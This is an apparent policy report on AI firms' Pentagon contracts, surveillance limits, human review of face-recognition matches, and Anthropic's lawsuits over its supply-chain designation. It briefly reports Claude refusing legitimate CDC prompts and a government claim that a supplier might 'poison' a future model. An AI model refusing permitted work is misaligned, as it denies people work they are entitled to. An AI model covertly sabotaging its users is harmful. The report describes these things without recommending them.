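- Authorization comes before collection. A judge or another independent official decides whether the government may gather the data at all. American police usually need a warrant to search a home, and a special court handles many intelligence cases under FISA, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978.
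- Match review comes after a machine has produced a result. A person checks whether the face, voice or phone really belongs to the suspect.
- Audit comes last. An inspector reads the records of who searched for what, and may discover, say, an officer who looked up a former girlfriend.

"In the loop" means only that a person reviews the matches an AI system produces. To see what this leaves out, suppose a Pentagon office wants to know who protested outside an Army base in Texas. It buys a month of location records for every phone in the city, and an AI model lists the names and home addresses of people whose phones were at the gate during the protest. An analyst checks each name and removes the mistakes.

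The analyst has reviewed the matches correctly, and the Pentagon now has an accurate list of protesters. Match review protects people from a machine's errors, but here the danger comes from its accurate matches. The people on the list needed a judge who could refuse the purchase or, failing that, an auditor who could have the list destroyed.

### Data the government can buy

The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company. But many apps record where their users go, and data brokers sell those records to businesses and government agencies. Under current American practice, no judge reviews an agency's purchase of them. Fortune's *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026) quotes Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, who says that buying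 such data in bulk and analyzing it with AI may amount to mass surveillance, and that no law forbids it.

The Pentagon already buys data on Americans. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency paid for access to Americans' phone locations without a warrant, with its lawyers' approval. A declassified 2022 intelligence report also describes such purchases. Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security work, nevertheless told a questioner on X that the Pentagon "has no legal authority to do this".

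Laperruque (2026) writes in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* that the government has never published its reasons for considering these purchases constitutional after the 2018 ruling, and that no independent court has reviewed them. The government therefore buys the data without first getting authorization, and in practice the main limit on its use has been the number of analysts available to study it. Amodei argues that AI removes this limit because it can combine scattered, individually harmless records into a full picture of anyone's life, "automatically and at massive scale".

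### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic's objection to fully autonomous weapons was conditional, but it rejected mass domestic surveillance outright as incompatible with democratic values. Better software or more reviewers would not resolve its objection to surveillance.

According to Axios' *OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks* (2026), the company also wanted the contract to explicitly ban collecting Americans' public information in bulk, including location, browsing and financial records bought from brokers, but the Pentagon refused.

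Anthropic's limit still depends on two undefined words. "Mass" has no numerical threshold, so the Pentagon could argue that monitoring a few thousand protesters in one city doesn't qualify. "Domestic" excludes everyone abroad. Amodei supports lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence, and using a model to sort the phone records of an entire foreign city would not violate his limit. Microsoft applied a broader limit in 2025, when it cut off services to an Israeli intelligence unit over the surveillance of Palestinians.

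### OpenAI's two texts

OpenAI's summary of its deal rules out "mass domestic surveillance", but the contract language OpenAI published on February 28 was narrower. Under that language, the system "shall not be used for unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information".

Almost any rule counts as a constraint, so an office that monitored a whole city under a written procedure could claim to comply. The term "private information" leaves a second gap, because records that anyone can buy may not count as private. Kate Waters, an OpenAI spokesperson, gave a much broader interpretation that would have made a better clause than the one in the contract. In a statement carried by techyes, she said the Pentagon could not use the system "to collect or analyze Americans' data in a bulk, open-ended, or generalized way".

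Users and employees protested, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded that the rushed deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy", as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports. On March 2 OpenAI announced two more sentences for the deal. The first prohibits "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals". The second records the Pentagon's understanding that this rules out "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of those people, including through the "procurement or use" of purchased personal data.

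This wording is an improvement. On its face, it forbids the list of protesters. It also mentions purchased data, on which the Pentagon had refused Anthropic's request. How much else it forbids depends on what a few of its words mean.

"Intentionally" matters because of what intelligence agencies call incidental collection. An agency that gathers foreigners' messages in bulk knows it will also gather those of Americans who write to them, but it calls the Americans' messages incidental because the Americans were not its target. Laperruque gives the example of US Special Operations Command, which bought location records from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If only 1% of the users were Americans, the military acquired the movements of nearly a million Americans, arguably without "deliberate" tracking of any of them.

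OpenAI could argue that without the word, the Pentagon would breach the contract whenever an American's name turned up in a foreign suspect's email. But a contract could allow for that and still require the military to delete what it collects on Americans by accident, or to get a judge's permission before searching it, and the published sentences require neither.

Under FISA, "U.S. persons" covers citizens, permanent residents (green card holders), most companies incorporated in the United States and groups made up largely of citizens and permanent residents. "Nationals" adds a small number of people, mainly from American Samoa. Foreign students, tourists and immigrants without papers are neither, so the addition does not protect them even while they are in the country.

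"Surveillance" may cover less than it seems to. The government has long maintained that only collection is surveillance. On that view, an official who searches for an American by name in messages the government already holds is not conducting surveillance. The reference to "use" of purchased data suggests that OpenAI wanted searches to be covered. But they are covered only if they amount to "tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", and the published text doesn't define those terms.

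OpenAI also says the Pentagon "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), will not use the service without a new agreement. This would exclude the agency known to have bought Americans' phone locations. However, the contract language that OpenAI quotes does not include this affirmation. Brad Carson, a former Army under secretary whose political group receives money from Anthropic, told The Intercept he doesn't believe it is in the contract. Laperruque asks whether an intelligence agency could have another Pentagon office run its searches.

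A third OpenAI red line concerns "high-stakes automated decisions", such as social credit systems. The contract clause behind it has the same weakness as the one on weapons, because it keeps the AI from taking over such decisions only where existing law or policy already requires a person to approve them.

### Google's ambiguous sentence

In a public statement reported by Axios, Google opposes using AI for "domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weaponry without appropriate human oversight". The contract sentence that The Next Web quoted has the same structure. If "without appropriate human oversight" applies to both items, Google accepts domestic mass surveillance as long as it has appropriate human oversight.

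Google may have meant to rule out mass surveillance altogether and apply the condition only to weapons. American courts have a rule of thumb for each reading. One applies a closing phrase only to the nearest item, and the other applies it to every item in a short parallel list. The second fits this sentence slightly better, but a comma or a different word order would have made the meaning clear.

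The question may never reach a court. Charlie Bullock, the lawyer who said Google's "should not" carries no legal weight, sees at least some contractual guarantee against certain kinds of mass surveillance in OpenAI's deal but none in Google's (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). Google had a firmer rule until February 2025, when it dropped its 2018 public promise not to build AI for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.

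The protest example shows how far apart these texts are.

| Text | Would it forbid the list of protesters? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's demand | Yes, if one city counts as "mass"; the requested ban on bulk collection would also stop the purchase |
| OpenAI, February 28 | Doubtful, because the data was for sale and the office could point to some constraint |
| OpenAI, March 2 | Yes for citizens and permanent residents, unless the Pentagon says it was looking for foreign agents and found the others incidentally |
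| Google | No, if the analyst's check counts as appropriate oversight; even if it doesn't, "should not" may not bind the Pentagon |

### Two pairs of eyes in Europe

Human review of matches has become a working rule in face recognition. The software converts a photo into a set of numbers and looks for the most similar sets in a database. If it wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a million, and the database holds ten million faces, a search for somebody who isn't in it will return about ten strangers. These strangers would be the hardest for a human to rule out, because the software picked them for their resemblance to the suspect.

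The European Union's AI Act specifies match review more exactly than any of the company texts do. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, nobody may act on an identification by a remote biometric system, such as face recognition on camera footage, unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Designers must also help reviewers stay aware of automation bias.

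The two-person rule does not apply to police, migration, border or asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law, and those are the authorities most likely to use such a system. Where the rule does apply, one of the two reviewers can be the person operating the system, according to an explanatory passage of the act quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

The act also requires authorization, match review and audit, all set out in the European Commission's *Article 26*. Police who search recorded footage for a particular suspect need authorization from a judge or an administrative authority within 48 hours at the latest. If the authority refuses, they must stop and delete the data. They can't rely on a match alone to make a decision that harms someone legally. They must also document every search and report on their searches each year.

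But the police need no authorization for the "initial identification" of a possible suspect based on verifiable facts linked to the crime. Identifying an unknown face in a bank's security footage would probably qualify, and such searches have led to many of the known wrongful arrests in the United States. For live face recognition in public places, the European Commission's *Recital 35* calls for specific authorization of each use.

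The EU's AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, but it does cover those that police also use. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) argues that the exclusion conflicts with a 2020 ruling of the EU's top court, which allowed such exemptions only for purely governmental activity. Privacy International's *statement for Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns about armies adopting face recognition built for civilian use. Its example is Clearview AI, an American company that copied millions of photos from the internet and reportedly offers its software to militaries.

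The two-person rule has also not taken effect. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that an amendment moved its start date for this class of systems from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027. One reason is that the technical standards for these systems are late, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

### "An investigative lead only"

Many American police departments have a simpler rule. Officers can treat a face match as a lead, like an anonymous tip, but they need other evidence before they arrest anyone. Officers have repeatedly broken this rule or followed it in a way that made it useless.

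In *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, Yu and Wessler list fourteen people whom American police wrongly arrested after a false match. Both writers work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represents several of the fourteen. By June 2026 the ACLU had counted fifteen such arrests (*Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest*, 2026).

The case of Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma, shows how a lead turns into an identification. In 2019 and 2020 someone withdrew thousands of dollars from other people's accounts at banks in Maryland. A bank investigator sent a security photo to an email list of police and private investigators. Somebody on the list ran it through face recognition and replied with Williams's name. The investigator told police in one county that the match came from software, but told police in two others only that the suspect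 had been "recognized".

Detectives compared the photos, thought the two women looked alike and obtained warrants without telling the court about the software. Williams had never been to Maryland, and social media posts placed her in Oklahoma at the time, but she spent six months in jail.

Several people had reviewed this match, and a court had authorized the warrants. This oversight failed because the reviewers were all judging the same resemblance, and the court did not know where the name had come from.

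Witnesses can fail for the same reason. In at least seven of the wrongful arrests, police put the software's candidate in a photo lineup with people who looked less like the suspect, and the witness picked the lookalike. The witness's choice only repeated the software's comparison, so it was not the independent evidence it appeared to be.

Evidence that would have cleared people was often easy to get. Trevis Williams, arrested in New York in April 2025, was eight inches taller and seventy pounds heavier than the suspect. Porcha Woodruff, arrested in Detroit, was eight months pregnant. Robert Dillon of Florida lived more than 300 miles from the restaurant where a man had tried to lure a child, and an employee there described the suspect as a "regular". According to Dillon's lawsuit, police left this out when they applied for the warrant, along with a license-plate search that found no trace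 of his car nearby.

Courts are starting to attach consequences to breaking the rule. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for check fraud in 2024, although he was not at the bank when someone presented the check. He alleges in his complaint that department policy treated face recognition matches only as leads. On November 6, 2026, a federal judge let his suit against the detective proceed, ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The judge also denied the detective immunity at this stage. Angela Lipps, a Tennessee woman who spent months in jail over a case in North Dakota, is suing the city of Fargo and a detective for $10 million (TechSpot, *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake*, 2026).

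A settlement in Detroit and a law in Indiana have tightened the rule. Detroit police may no longer seek an arrest warrant based only on a facial recognition match and a photo lineup. This restriction is better designed than a requirement for a second reviewer. Two European reviewers who separately compare the same two photos may both mistake a good lookalike for the suspect, and people make many mistakes when matching unfamiliar faces, even in calm experiments. A detective who has to find out where the suspect was that day will learn something that wasn't in the software's data.

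### The police case

Police reply that reviewed matches solve serious crimes and that known mistakes are rare. New York's police department received 9,850 requests for face searches in 2019 and found 2,510 possible matches, including matches in 68 murder cases and 66 rape cases. The department used to say that it knew of no false arrest in the city based on a match, but that has not been true since the arrest of Trevis Williams.

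London's Metropolitan Police has better figures because it counts outcomes. In the year to September 2025, its live cameras scanned about 3.1 million faces and produced 2,077 alerts. The police made 962 arrests and counted ten false alerts, or about one in every 200 alerts. Eight of the ten involved Black people. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* notes that most face recognition algorithms have shown bias in US government tests, though the best now show very small differences between groups.

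These numbers are good evidence for live matching against a short list of wanted people. The officer who reviews an alert can ask the person in front of them for a name and identification, so a mistake usually means a delay of a few minutes. They provide less evidence about searches of old, grainy images in huge databases, where the review may consist of a detective looking at two photos. New York's 2,510 were only possible matches, and the department did not report how many led to the right person. London's results also don't show how many of the 962 people the police would have caught anyway, or whether those arrests justify scanning three million faces.

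The total number of wrongful arrests in the US is unknown, because defendants who never learn that software supplied their name can't report a false match. The known cases are few compared with the number of searches. The ACLU's count plus the Kentucky case comes to about sixteen, while Clearview AI said in 2023 that US police had run nearly a million searches on its software alone.

### Face scans by immigration officers

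US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has taken the opposite approach from Detroit. In 2025 it gave its officers Mobile Fortify, a phone app that identifies people on the street. The officer points the camera at someone's face, and the app compares it with government photos, about 200 million of them according to the news site 404 Media, which revealed the app that June. According to internal documents the site later published, people can't decline a scan, and the government keeps the photos for 15 years, including those of citizens. Illinois and Chicago, which sued in January 2026 over immigration raids, said officers had used the app more than 100,000 times.

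Nobody authorizes these scans in advance, so the main safeguard at the scene is the officer's own judgment. The company clauses don't apply, because they cover Pentagon contracts and ICE belongs to the Department of Homeland Security. Europe's two-person rule might not apply in a similar case either, because it has an exception for migration authorities.

An officer on the street is well placed to review a match because the person can explain who they are and show papers. But Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said in October 2025 that ICE officials had described a match as a "definitive" determination of a person's status, and that an officer could ignore even an American birth certificate if the app indicated that the holder was a foreigner. Homeland Security has defended the app as lawful and says it returns a name only when there is a close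 match.

In January 2026, 404 Media reported on an officer's testimony about a woman whom immigration agents had detained in Oregon. Agents scanned her face twice, and the app returned two different names, both wrong.

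## Can a company enforce its limits against a government?

A limit on weapons or surveillance protects people only if the company can find out when the Pentagon crosses it and can respond. Both are hard on a classified network, where the customer decides who sees what. The company's main tools are the terms of the contract, the right to end it, technical safeguards, staff with security clearances, and refusal to sell. Anthropic refused to sell in February 2026, and two courts have since disagreed about what the government may do to a company that refuses.

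### "Any lawful use"

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth issued an AI strategy with a section headed, in part, "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". In the strategy, he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. The Pentagon had already asked Anthropic for the same language in fall 2025, while the two were discussing adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the military's AI platform.

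The phrase "any lawful use" adds no limit beyond the law, which binds the Pentagon with or without a contract. The Pentagon's own lawyers also make the first judgment about what is lawful. On their reading, the phrase covers both lethal autonomous weapons and buying Americans' phone locations without a warrant.

A single standard does have practical advantages. An officer who works with models from several companies would otherwise have to remember several usage policies, possibly in the middle of an operation.

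### Contract terms

Anthropic's lawsuit in California provides the best public evidence of what a supplier can see. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's limits on military use were "purely contractual". The company could not read the Pentagon's prompts or enforce the limits technically. A monitor in Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security customers, gave each prompt a risk score, but it could not block anything and Anthropic could not see the scores.

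If an officer had used Claude to run a drone swarm, Anthropic might have learned of it from news reports. Asking about military uses also carried a risk. After American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, Anthropic reportedly raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role in the operation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The Pentagon later cited an Anthropic executive's questions about a military operation as a reason not to trust the company, although Amodei had already told officials that Anthropic did not object to that use.

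A company that managed to obtain proof of a breach could sue. But the usual remedy for a broken federal contract is money, which would not stop the prohibited use, and much of the evidence would be classified.

### Can a contract freeze the law?

OpenAI says its contract holds the Pentagon to the laws and policies of early 2026, even if the government later loosens them. When someone on X pointed out that the text refers only to "applicable law", Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI replied that the company "intended it to mean" the law at the time of signing.

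Howard and Versweyveld (2026) argue in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* that the published wording does not freeze the law. "All lawful purposes" carries no date, and American courts normally judge an act by the law in force when it occurs. For example, in 1871 a railroad gave a couple named Mottley free passes for life to settle an injury claim. Congress banned free passes in 1906, and in 1911 the Supreme Court refused to enforce the railroad's promise.

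The closest precedent Howard and Versweyveld cite is *United States v. Winstar* (1996). Regulators had promised favorable accounting rules to savings banks that took over failing ones, and Congress then abolished those rules. The banks' contracts required them to obey "all applicable statutes", which the Supreme Court took to include later statutes. Lawyers who want the old law to keep governing a contract add a "freezing clause", found mainly in international investment agreements. OpenAI has published no such clause. Its contract cites Directive 3000.09 by date, but Howard and Versweyveld read this as a description of current policy that creates no new duty.

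The railroad case is weaker support than it looks, because it shows only that a contract can't authorize what a later law forbids. OpenAI wants its contract to rule out uses that a later policy allows. The Pentagon can agree to that, just as a tenant can promise not to keep explosives in a warehouse where the law would permit them. *Winstar* also helps both sides, because the banks won damages on the ground that the government had taken on the risk of the rules changing.

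In OpenAI's case, the published text contains no comparable promise. The weapons clause depends on Pentagon policy, which Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI said the Pentagon can change "whenever it wants" (quoted in Howard and Versweyveld). Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor and former Justice Department attorney, doubted that the terms were "substantive restrictions". Brad Carson, whose political group receives money from Anthropic, agreed with an OpenAI employee's description of the extra wording as "window dressing".

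Mulligan's account of what OpenAI intended could matter if a court found the contract's wording ambiguous, but OpenAI would probably have to show that the Pentagon understood the wording the same way. OpenAI has published only excerpts, so the full contract might contain a freezing clause. Howard and Versweyveld would be surprised if it did, since OpenAI presumably published the language that best supported its case.

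### Ending the contract

For OpenAI, which runs its models itself in the cloud, terminating the contract should cut off the Pentagon's access.

Anthropic had less power to enforce its limits because it could not "access, alter, or shut down" a Claude model once the model was on the Pentagon's systems. If Anthropic had stopped working with the Pentagon, the model could have kept running until the Pentagon removed it.

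The government may also refuse to let a supplier leave immediately. When Hegseth broke with Anthropic, he announced that it would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. President Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition.

Trump's June memorandum on military AI, NSPM-11, calls for contracts that prevent suppliers from disabling or degrading mission-critical systems without federal approval, according to Small Wars Journal's summary. A company with that term in its contract might need the Pentagon's permission to cut off its access, even if the Pentagon had broken the contract.

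### The safety stack

Of the five tools, only filters and classifiers can block a request as it happens. OpenAI claims "full discretion" over its safety stack, including the right to run and update classifiers. Google, by contrast, must help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request, according to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* (2026), which relays a report by The Information.

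| | Anthropic, before the break | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it see how the military uses its model? | No | Partly; it says it can "independently verify" its red lines | Not on classified networks cut off from the internet |
| Who controls the filters? | The monitor on Claude Gov could not block anything | OpenAI, by its own account | Google, but it must help adjust them on request |
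| Can it stop a use? | Only by training refusals into a later model, which the Pentagon would test first | Yes, if a classifier recognizes the use | It has no right to "control or veto" lawful decisions |

OpenAI's position is much stronger on paper, but the contract language it has published does not include the right to full discretion.

The Pentagon would be unlikely to give any supplier a veto over its operations, so Google's lack of one matters less than it may seem. Google's duty to adjust filters is the more unusual concession. If a filter blocked a surveillance request that the Pentagon considered lawful, Google would have to help change the filter to allow it.

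Safeguards can also block legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, perhaps because questions about dangerous germs can resemble questions about weapons. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Government lawyers later cited the incident against the company.

### Cleared staff

OpenAI's engineers and researchers with security clearances may see things that no filter would catch, but a clearance doesn't entitle them to see every operation.

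Suppose an OpenAI engineer notices that an office is using the model to choose targets without human review. She can object to the officer in charge or stop helping, but the published terms give her no authority to halt anything. She also can't describe a secret program to colleagues who aren't cleared for it, and those colleagues may include the executives with the power to end the contract. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts even though it had a Top Secret facility clearance, granted after 18 months of vetting.

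OpenAI will also join a Pentagon working group with other AI labs and cloud providers. It can raise general concerns there, but it describes the group as a forum for dialogue and claims no power to investigate complaints.

### Refusing to sell

A company that never supplies its model does not need to monitor how the customer uses it. Google chose not to supply its model when it left the Pentagon's drone-swarm contest. It also withdrew from military work in 2018, when about 4,000 employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a contract to analyze drone footage with AI. Google let the contract lapse and Palantir took over the work, which has since grown into a $13 billion program, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*.

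A company that refuses to join a project seldom stops it. Hegseth made the same point to Anthropic in February, when he said the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. He could have turned to one of them and taken no further action.

### The ultimatum and the blacklist

The Pentagon had used Claude under Anthropic's limits for some time before awarding the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. That fall, it asked Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged draft contract language for three months.

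On February 24, Hegseth met Amodei, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", and gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. He threatened to declare it a supply-chain risk if it refused, or possibly to invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the second that the government needs it.

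Amodei refused on February 26. The next afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on March 3, relying on a four-page memo in which Michael called Anthropic a "hostile party". On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

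Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9, because the Pentagon had relied on two laws.

| | Section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage, maliciously add functions or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
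| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Result | Anthropic won on August 27 | Anthropic lost on September 25 |

### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on March 26 and ruled against them in August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment. Michael had written in his memo that the risk had grown because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". She also found that the government had violated the company's right to due process by giving it no chance to respond before the punishment.

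Lin read Section 3252 as a law against covert sabotage that does not cover a supplier openly insisting on contract terms. Michael had first told the court that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation. When the evidence showed that the company couldn't do this, the government argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. Lin found no basis for expecting this and noted that the Pentagon tests each new model before using it.

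The government conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to order contractors to boycott Anthropic. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier and to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully.

### The appeals ruling

The Washington court had been less sympathetic from the start, refusing in April to suspend the other designation while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed "financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military gets vital AI during a war.

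In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld Anthropic's designation under a 2018 law, which covers the risk that "any person" will manipulate a product to deny its use. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks for government users. A dispute over a military operation abroad had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

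The majority held that the definition didn't require a bad motive because it "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It accepted that Anthropic may have no remote off switch, but said the Pentagon needs new versions and can't rely on AI that stays "trapped in amber". It rejected the free-speech claim because, in its view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation.

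Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The law lists "manipulate" alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so she thought the word should mean something similarly deceptive. She did not think Congress had aimed the law at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the defense secretary's demands or risk the same label.

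The majority is right that "any person" is broader than "an adversary". But its reasoning could apply to almost any AI supplier, since all the leading ones train their models to refuse some requests. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the hearing in May, Katsas called Claude "unpredictable" and Rao called it a "fundamental black box". Both descriptions fit GPT and Gemini equally well. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model.

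The ruling creates a problem for OpenAI because the better its safeguards work, the more closely they resemble the risk that the court described. OpenAI can update its classifiers at any time, which gives it more power to deny the Pentagon a function than Anthropic had over a model it couldn't change. OpenAI accepted use for "all lawful purposes", so the Pentagon has no present reason to use the law against it.

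Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's complaint that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words described different threats. CCIA, a technology trade group, warns of uncertainty for contractors in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

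The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. The full court has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the September ruling leaves the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude in force.

### NSPM-11 and uncooperative suppliers

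Other suppliers would still face pressure if Anthropic won on rehearing. NSPM-11 directs Hegseth, the director of national intelligence and other agency heads to end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" that conflicts with the memorandum's policy. They can grant waivers of up to a year but must report them to the president's science and national security advisers.

Ending a company's contract is a milder punishment than a supply-chain designation, and probably easier to defend in court, because agencies have broad power to end contracts. The risk of losing a contract also gives a company a reason not to use its safeguards. A supplier might keep its contract after blocking one request, but blocking the same kind of request every week could look like a pattern.

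### Who should decide?

The government's case rests on the sound principle that decisions about force belong with elected leaders and the officers who answer to them, because voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. Amodei accepts this, and wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, adds the practical concern that a supplier of critical AI creates "operational uncertainty" when it keeps control over lawful military uses.

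As an example of that uncertainty, Michael said that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. If that is accurate, he had good reason to object, because no commander would want to call a supplier for permission while missiles are approaching.

Suppliers can also appeal to a sound principle, that a free country doesn't normally make people build things they consider unsafe or wrong. Engineers also often know how a product fails before its users do. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic based its proposed limits on its understanding of how its models behave and was not second-guessing military expertise.

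The two principles are compatible as long as a company states its limits before the sale and the government can buy elsewhere. They conflict if a company can secretly switch off a weapon during a battle, or if the government responds to a company's refusal by doing more than taking its business elsewhere. Anthropic stated its limits openly, had no off switch and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

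The principle that elected officials control the military would justify canceling Anthropic's contract. It would also justify keeping Claude out of other contractors' military software, since the Pentagon could otherwise come to depend on it. It does not justify forbidding a company that makes truck parts for the Army from using Claude to answer customers' emails, as Hegseth's February order did.

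### A stricter contract

A research scientist who later left Google DeepMind over the company's Pentagon deal drafted terms that would have addressed some of these problems. The 25-page proposal had two main limits. Google's AI could not be part of a system that selects and attacks targets without appropriate human control over each engagement, even if Google supplied only one component. It also could not turn bulk data into profiles of people who were not already specific subjects of an investigation. The proposal exempted logistics, research, and defenses against incoming munitions.

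These limits would cover the remote targeting that OpenAI's cloud-only rule does not. The second would also prohibit the list of protesters outside an Army base, whatever their nationality. The word "appropriate" is as open to argument here as in Directive 3000.09.

Under the enforcement plan, a neutral auditor acceptable to both sides would check compliance. With the right clearances, the auditor could inspect classified uses without showing them to Google, and could report a breach but not interrupt an operation. If the Pentagon insisted on "any lawful use", Google would ask for the legal memos explaining why the intended uses were lawful, and could then decline any uses that failed its standards.

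A board of seven senior Google employees would advise on military contracts. Two of them would come from the cloud division, which sells to the Pentagon. The board could delay a deal by no more than ten days, and executives could overrule it, but an annual report to the company's AI staff would disclose that they had. If Congress passed substantial laws on these uses, Google could drop its own limits.

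Google signed its classified deal in April without these terms. The Pentagon might not have accepted them anyway, because Hegseth's January strategy rules out limits beyond those in the law. An auditor would have left decisions about force to elected leaders while making it much harder to break a promise unnoticed.

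## How well do people catch a machine's mistakes?

An auditor could confirm that a person approved every strike and still not know whether that person would have noticed a mistake. Human review protects people only if reviewers catch a good share of the machine's errors, and researchers can measure that share. They look for automation bias, where people follow wrong advice or overlook a danger because the machine raised no alarm, and for the opposite failing, algorithm aversion, where people reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

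Suppose, to use invented figures, that targeting software makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 of them are wrong. A reviewer who catches 80% of the errors lets 20 through. If she comes to defer to the software and catches only 30%, she lets 70 through.

If engineers improve the software until only 50 recommendations in 1,000 are wrong, the deferential reviewer still lets 35 of them through, more than the alert reviewer did with software that made twice as many errors. This could happen in practice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review of earlier experiments, which found that people follow wrong advice more often when a machine is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.

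Alertness can also lead a reviewer to reject correct recommendations. If the alert reviewer rejects 10% of the 900 correct ones, she turns down those 90 along with the 80 bad ones, so more than half of her rejections are mistakes. A commander who is short of targets may well complain about the 90 before anyone discovers the 20 errors she missed.

### Friendly or enemy aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest military experiment, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). (Michael Horowitz's Pentagon office worked on Directive 3000.09.) They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. Participants practiced five times with feedback, then did ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds, they then received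 advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

People given random AI advice on a two-way choice changed their first answer 23% of the time. Random advice would agree with the first answer about half the time, so they probably gave way in nearly half of the disagreements. The estimated chance of switching was highest among people who knew a little about AI, at 25%, compared with 20% for those with the least background in AI and 16% for those with the most.

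The experiment is better evidence about who takes a machine's advice than about who catches its mistakes. The advice was often right, so switching wasn't necessarily a mistake. Participants also got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right on average, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice.

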